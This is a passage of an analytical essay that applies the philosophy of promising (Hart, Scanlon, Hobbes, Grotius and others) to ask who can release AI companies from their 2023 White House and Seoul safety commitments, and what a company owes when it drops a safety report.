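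The two sets of AI promises have been neglected in different ways. The White House list has stood at 16 companies since July 2024 and is now on an archived website, much as the Responsibility Deal's list stood at 776. British officials were still updating the Seoul list seven months after Labour took office, when they added four companies, but they were recording only who had promised. NHTSA also recorded what each company had done, so it was publicly known that Jaguar Land Rover was at zero.

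## Who may declare a pledge lapsed, superseded or still binding?

A company cannot end its own promise by declaring it over. Under the ordinary rule, only the person who received the promise can release the company from it, and the 2023 White House text does not identify that person. The companies most plausibly made the majority of their promises to the public, so the recipient of those promises did not change with the administration in January 2025. The public also has no obvious way to release the companies. Anyone can still argue that a promise has lapsed or been superseded, but others can check that claim against the wording and the facts.

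### The ordinary rule

If Ann promises to drive Ben to the airport, Ben can release her from the promise, but she can't release herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) explains that people owe most moral duties to everyone but owe a promise only to whoever received it. It quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought that the recipient gains a "temporary authority or sovereignty" over what the promiser does in that one matter. T. M. Scanlon starts from the expectations that promises create rather than from authority, but he also lets the recipient release the promiser. On his principle, someone who deliberately leads another person to expect that they will do something, knowing that the person wants to be sure of it, must normally do it unless that person consents to their not doing it.

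Sakharova (2024), in *(Mis)Understanding Correlativity in Contractual Relations*, collects similar statements, including Joseph Raz's view that the recipient can grant release "at any time and at his complete discretion". She thinks such statements are wrong about contracts, because each party also has a right to perform its own side, so neither is simply in charge of the other. But she limits her argument to contract law, and the 2023 commitments are not contracts.

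Thomas Hobbes explained why people who make a promise cannot release themselves from it. Whoever "can bind, can release", he wrote, so a man with an obligation only to himself has no obligation. If Google could release itself from its pledge to publish safety reports, the pledge would have been only a plan.

Some promises fit the rule badly. In *Promises without release*, Pruss (2015) imagines promising to fire an employee who is inexcusably late for one more meeting with senior management. The promise would be pointless if the employee could waive it on arriving late. Oaths raise a different problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kyle Fruh argues that people who swear an oath take on an obligation without owing it to anybody, which leaves nobody to grant release. Hugo Grotius described something similar in the seventeenth century. In *On Promises*, a chapter of his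 treatise on law, he distinguishes a bare assertion, which does not bind, from a promise that binds but gives nobody the right to demand performance, and from a promise that does give someone that right.

In the White House text, the companies "commit", "agree" or "pledge" to do things throughout, which suggests that in 2023 they did more than tell the public their plans. The commitments could still be oaths rather than promises to someone, since the text names no recipient. But people who make public promises usually have an audience in mind, and there are four plausible candidates.

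### To whom did the companies make the promises?

Many people at the time would have said that the companies made their pledges to Biden. After the 2024 election, a FedScoop subheading described them as pledges "made to the current administration", and NIST had used nearly the same words. On this view, only Biden's officials could have released the companies, and they left office without doing so.

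A promise does not normally end because its recipient has gone, so the companies' promises did not necessarily end when those officials left. Philosophers have long discussed a case in which someone makes a promise to a companion on a desert island, and the companion then dies. The survivor can no longer disappoint anyone by breaking the promise, yet he still seems to have an obligation, and the dead companion cannot release him from it. If the companies made their promises to Biden's White House, its departure removed the only body that could have released them.

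Safety reports are mostly for readers outside the administration, so a company could not justify dropping them by replying that an administration is not a dying friend. The company might see its commitments as a contribution to Biden's program, like a promise to knock on doors for a candidate, which ends with her campaign. But that would not cover safety reports, and neither does the argument from lost purpose. Biden's own staff did not describe the promises as a favour to him, either. Jeff Zients, his chief of staff, said the key was for the companies to perform and "earn the public's trust", according to Michigan Public (2023).

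The companies might instead have made their promises to the United States, with Biden's officials acting on its behalf. A familiar rule of international law suggests that such promises would outlast his administration. A state's obligations survive a change of government because the state owes them and the government only acts for it. In 1923 William Howard Taft, arbitrating a dispute between Britain and Costa Rica, held that even the acts of a dictator whom Britain had never recognised could in principle bind Costa Rica after his fall. Claims survive in the same way as debts, so someone who owes money to the US Treasury still owes it after a new president takes office.

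The rule does not settle the matter, because in 2023 the companies made the promises. The eight commitments placed no obligation on the United States that could have passed to Trump. He could have inherited a claim to the companies' performance, but only if the companies had given that claim to the United States. Nothing in the text establishes that they had. If they did, Trump inherited both the claim and the power to release them from their promises. On this view, the promises easily survived the election, but the White House could end them with one letter.

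The companies may also have made the promises to one another. Margaret Gilbert analyses a promise as a joint commitment, which people create by openly expressing their readiness to commit together and which none of them can undo alone. The idea has some appeal here because a developer that spends three weeks testing a model falls behind rivals that don't, so each company had a reason to want the others' promises. But nothing in the White House text makes one company's promise depend on another's, and it lets "individual companies" add commitments of their own. Apple joined alone a year after the first seven, with no sign that it needed the other companies' agreement. Another difficulty is that if the companies owed the promises only to one another, they could cancel all eight by mutual agreement.

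Most of the commitments are best read as promises to the public. In the White House text, companies have a duty "to do right by the public and earn the people's trust", and in the promise on reports they acknowledge that "users should understand" what AI systems can and cannot do. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), a law firm's commentary published four days after the first announcement, pointed out that senior people from each company had publicly affirmed the principles at the White House, and that some companies had then announced them on their websites. This comes close to meeting Scanlon's conditions, because the companies deliberately led people to expect certain conduct, knew that people wanted the assurance, and meant to give it.

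The main difficulty with this answer is that the person who benefits from a promise is not always the person who received it. If a man promises his neighbour that he will teach her son the piano, the son benefits, but the mother can cancel the lessons. Perhaps the White House likewise received the companies' pledges, and the public was only their beneficiary. This objection would be convincing if the companies had given their assurances to Biden's officials in private, but they gave them publicly, partly to win the public over.

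The public also never accepted the pledges. Stephen Darwall compares a promise to a gift, which nobody can give to a person who refuses it. But the public did not refuse, and Raz thinks silence is enough. In an example Sakharova quotes, he promises to visit someone in hospital, and he must still come even though the patient says nothing. Hallie Liberto goes further, arguing that acceptance can come after the promise has taken effect, including when the recipient was absent or when nobody yet knew who the recipient would be. Someone who first used a chatbot in 2026 could be such a recipient.

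If the public holds the claim, it is hard to see how the public could give it up. No petition or opinion poll could represent everyone who uses these models. A law passed by the public's representatives is probably the closest thing to its consent, and the duration clause gives regulation almost exactly that role. The clause therefore fits this view better than the others. If the companies had been making a promise to Biden's White House, they would more naturally have said that it would last as long as his administration.

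The eight promises may not all be owed to the same recipient. The second commits companies to share information with one another and with governments, and each recipient can presumably waive its own part. If CAISI asked Anthropic to stop telling it about attempts to get around safeguards, Anthropic could stop. It would still have to tell the other companies, and it would still owe its safety reports to everyone else.

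### Ending, interpreting and complaining

Ending a promise and deciding what it means are separate powers, and someone with neither may still have standing to complain. If a paper mill promises the villagers downstream a monthly test, the villagers can release it from that promise. If the mill tests on 1 January and again on 28 February, the two sides may need somebody else to decide whether that counts as monthly. A newspaper in another county can't waive the test or decide what counts as monthly, but it can report that the mill has stopped testing.

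The table applies these distinctions to the people and bodies that might try to rule on the AI commitments. It assumes the companies made most of their promises to the public.

| Claimant | Can it end the promise? | Can it settle what the promise means? | Can it complain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company itself | No | No | Not applicable |
| The present government | Only what companies owe the government | Only through a court or regulator with a case to decide | Yes |
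| Officials who negotiated the text | Not since they left office | No, but they can give evidence | Yes, like anyone else |
| A co-broker | Only what companies owe it | No, but it can give evidence | Yes |
| The other signatories | Only what companies owe them | Only among themselves | Yes |
| Outside monitors | No | No | Yes |

Since none of them can settle the meaning for everyone, the fairest test of an ambiguous promise is what the company had reason to think its audience would understand. The grammar of the July 2023 phrase "current industry frontier" permits a reading in which Google could stop publishing reports by falling behind a rival. Few people who heard Google's promise would have understood it that way, so that reading is probably wrong.

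The company has a better case for making this judgment than Hobbes's rule suggests. It has to decide every day what to do, it knows why it made the promise, and nobody else has the job of deciding. A company that says a Californian law now covers the same issue is reporting that a condition for ending the promise has been met, rather than releasing itself, and it may be right. But it benefits if the promise has ended, so others should check its reasoning. It also cannot claim to be deciding on the public's behalf. Albrecht, a philosopher in the Stanford Encyclopedia's survey, lets someone who makes a promise stand in for the recipient only if they are already responsible for that recipient, such as a parent who promises a small child a good education.

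A company might argue instead that its promise was never binding because the government forced it to promise. Grotius dealt separately with promises "extorted by fear", and some Republicans have suspected Biden's officials of something similar. On 13 March 2025 Jim Jordan, who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to AI companies as part of an inquiry into whether the executive branch had "coerced or colluded with" them to censor speech. MLex's *US House Judiciary seeks documents about pressure on AI firms* (2025) lists the recipients, which are the same 16 companies that made the 2023 commitments, except that Alphabet replaces its subsidiary Google. Jordan's staff may well have taken the names from the White House list.

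This gives a company little support. The inquiry was about content moderation, and MLex's summary does not mention the commitments. None of the companies that answered FedScoop's questions a few months before the letters complained of pressure, though the incoming president would have welcomed the complaint. The law firm's commentary suggested that the companies had agreed only to the commitments they wanted.

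Trump's government has the best claim of any official body. It won an election, speaks for the United States, and can ask Congress to change the law. If anyone could waive a promise for the public, it would seem to be an elected president. But a president also has his own reasons for wanting American companies to release models quickly, and a public safety promise is most useful when the government would rather not wait. In Pruss's example, an employee who is late for work should not be able to waive the promise to fire him, and a government in a hurry is in a similar position. The president can act for the public by signing a law that Congress has passed, which might also satisfy the duration clause. Trump has not told Meta that it can skip safety reports, and doing so would at most waive the government's own claim.

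The officials who negotiated the 2023 text know things about it that nobody else outside the companies does. One of them could perhaps say whether "current industry frontier" was meant to refer to the frontier in July 2023 or on the day of a model's release, and a company would have to take that seriously. But any power they had to release companies from their pledges belonged to their offices, so they don't keep it after leaving. Their memories are also of limited use as evidence of what the promises mean, because the public had only the published words to go by.

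Britain and South Korea announced the Seoul commitments together, so one government might disown them while the other did not. Old American contract law offers a rough comparison in its rules for debts owed to two creditors. According to Wharton's *A Commentary On The Law Of Contracts*, when one joint promisee dies, only the survivor can sue, and a release by one counts as a release by both. Page's *The Law Of Contracts* gives the same rule on release but notes that equity, the branch of law concerned with fairness, would set aside a release that one promisee had given in collusion with the debtor to defraud the other. If the promisees' rights are separate, a dead promisee's rights pass to its own representatives and not to the remaining promisees, according to another section of that treatise, *Effect Of Several Interests*.

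If Britain and South Korea held one joint claim, South Korea could free OpenAI from the Seoul commitments without asking Britain. That is hard to believe, because the pledge was public and British ministers have since told Parliament that they are relying on it. It is more plausible that each government holds a separate claim, in which case South Korea could waive only what the companies owe South Korea. But the two governments may have no claim to waive, because they brokered the commitments and a broker is not usually a creditor. An estate agent who arranges the sale of a house cannot excuse the buyer from paying for it. Britain does have a more modest authority to record that a company has withdrawn, because it maintains the list of companies.

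The other signatories have a fair complaint when a rival skips an expensive step that they have taken. They could also help clarify what the pledge means, for example by agreeing on when a release is "significant" and publishing the definition. But a loose definition would suit all of them, so they would need an outsider with some authority, such as the committee that Trump planned for the 2026 accord.

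Outside monitors have arguably achieved the most despite having the least authority. When the Midas Project noticed that the 2023 commitments had disappeared from Anthropic's website, it drew a clearer answer from the company than FedScoop had. A monitor may even have grounds for complaint if no one promised it anything. John Rawls treated promising as a shared institution and held that someone who breaks a promise takes advantage of everyone who upholds that institution. Scanlon objected that a broken promise mainly harms the person who received it. That seems right, but others could still have a smaller complaint.

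The case against monitors is that they appoint themselves and may read a promise too strictly, as PauseAI arguably did in the Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute. A monitor's reading, like a company's, is only as good as the argument behind it, but the monitor does not save money if its reading prevails.

### A missing safety report in December 2026

Suppose that in mid-December 2026 a company that made the commitments in July 2023 releases a model more powerful than any other on the market but publishes no safety report. When a reporter asks why, a spokesperson replies that the commitments ended with the Biden administration. To separate the promise from the law, suppose also that SB 53 does not cover the model and that the company does not claim that European rules have replaced its promise.

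The spokesperson's answer is most relevant if the company made its promise to Biden's White House. Even then, the company has to explain why its promise ended with its recipient when the desert island promise apparently did not. The company has probably broken its promise, although it is hard to name anyone in particular it has wronged.

If the company made the promise to the United States, it needs a release from the present government, and it does not have one. If it asked for one, and an official with the president's authority wrote back that the government no longer wanted such reports, the company could launch its next model without a report. For the model already on the market, the letter would come too late to be a release and could only forgive a broken promise.

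If the companies made their promises to one another, those promises still bind them after Biden's departure. A company that stops complying without the others' agreement has broken its promise, and a rival that held back its own model for three weeks to finish a report would have good reason to be angry.

If the company made its promise to the public, it has also broken it. A hospital deciding whether to use the model does not have the test results and the account of the model's limitations that the company said it would publish. On this view, the company has to publish the report to put things right, whereas on the previous two it could do so with a letter or a phone call. A late report would repair some of the damage, though not for customers who had already started using the model.

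The remaining possibilities are that the company swore something like an oath or that it only described its plans. Nobody could have released the company from an oath, so it would be in breach. If it only described its plans, it has broken nothing, but the spokesperson's answer is still wrong because plans do not expire when a president leaves office. The company changed its mind, and it should have told the people who were expecting a report.

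The spokesperson would have done better to cite the duration clause instead of mentioning Biden, and to argue that regulation covering substantially the same issues had arrived. That argument has problems too, but it is at least about the terms of the promise.

### What an open withdrawal would change

Now suppose the same company had posted a notice in June 2026 that from December it would stop publishing safety reports under the 2023 commitments, and had explained why and described what customers would get instead.

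Strictly, giving notice would not end the promise either. If Ann tells Ben on Monday that she won't drive him to the airport on Friday, she is still in the wrong. But failing to turn up without warning would be much worse, because Monday's call gives Ben time to book a taxi. With six months' notice, the hospital could insist on seeing test results before signing a contract, or choose another supplier. Legislators who had assumed that the industry was publishing reports would learn that one large developer was about to stop.

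How much the notice achieves depends on why promises bind. If Hart is right that a promise gives its recipient authority over the matter, notice changes little, because the decision was not the company's to make. Judith Jarvis Thomson sees a promise as an invitation to rely on someone and thinks breaking it wrongs the recipient only if the recipient suffers a loss, so enough notice could remove most of the wrong. Scanlon's view is in between. He does not require a loss, so people who believed the company in 2023 could still object, but from June 2026 the company would no longer be leading anyone to expect a report.

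The company's reasons matter as well as its notice, because other people can test them. If the company said SB 53 had made its promise unnecessary, anyone could ask whether SB 53 covered its models. If it said its rivals had stopped publishing reports, the rivals could deny it. If a spokesperson first mentions the end of the commitments after the model is on sale, nobody can test the reasons before the release.

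Making withdrawal respectable is a real risk. If one leading developer left politely, others might follow within weeks, and a promise that a company can drop at six months' notice is little more than an obligation to itself, which Hobbes thought was no obligation at all. But a company that has lost interest in the 2023 commitments is unlikely to go on keeping them just because it has no accepted way to leave. It can quietly do less, and outsiders then cannot tell whether it is still keeping the promises or has forgotten about them. When Anthropic removed the commitments from its website, a sentence of explanation would have told outsiders whether it still considered itself bound by them.

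According to *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"*, a consumer regulator such as the FTC may treat a public promise as a representation to customers, as the FTC did when it brought cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow two US-EU data privacy programs. A company that ignores a promise but leaves it on its website may therefore be misleading its customers, which makes quiet abandonment riskier than an announced withdrawal.

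Quietly abandoning a pledge could also make a company's later promises less believable. Scanlon discusses a friend who has broken so many promises that nobody expects him to keep the next one. Five of the companies that made the 2023 commitments signed the White House accord in September 2026, and anyone deciding how far to trust those signatures has good reason to ask what happened to the earlier commitments.
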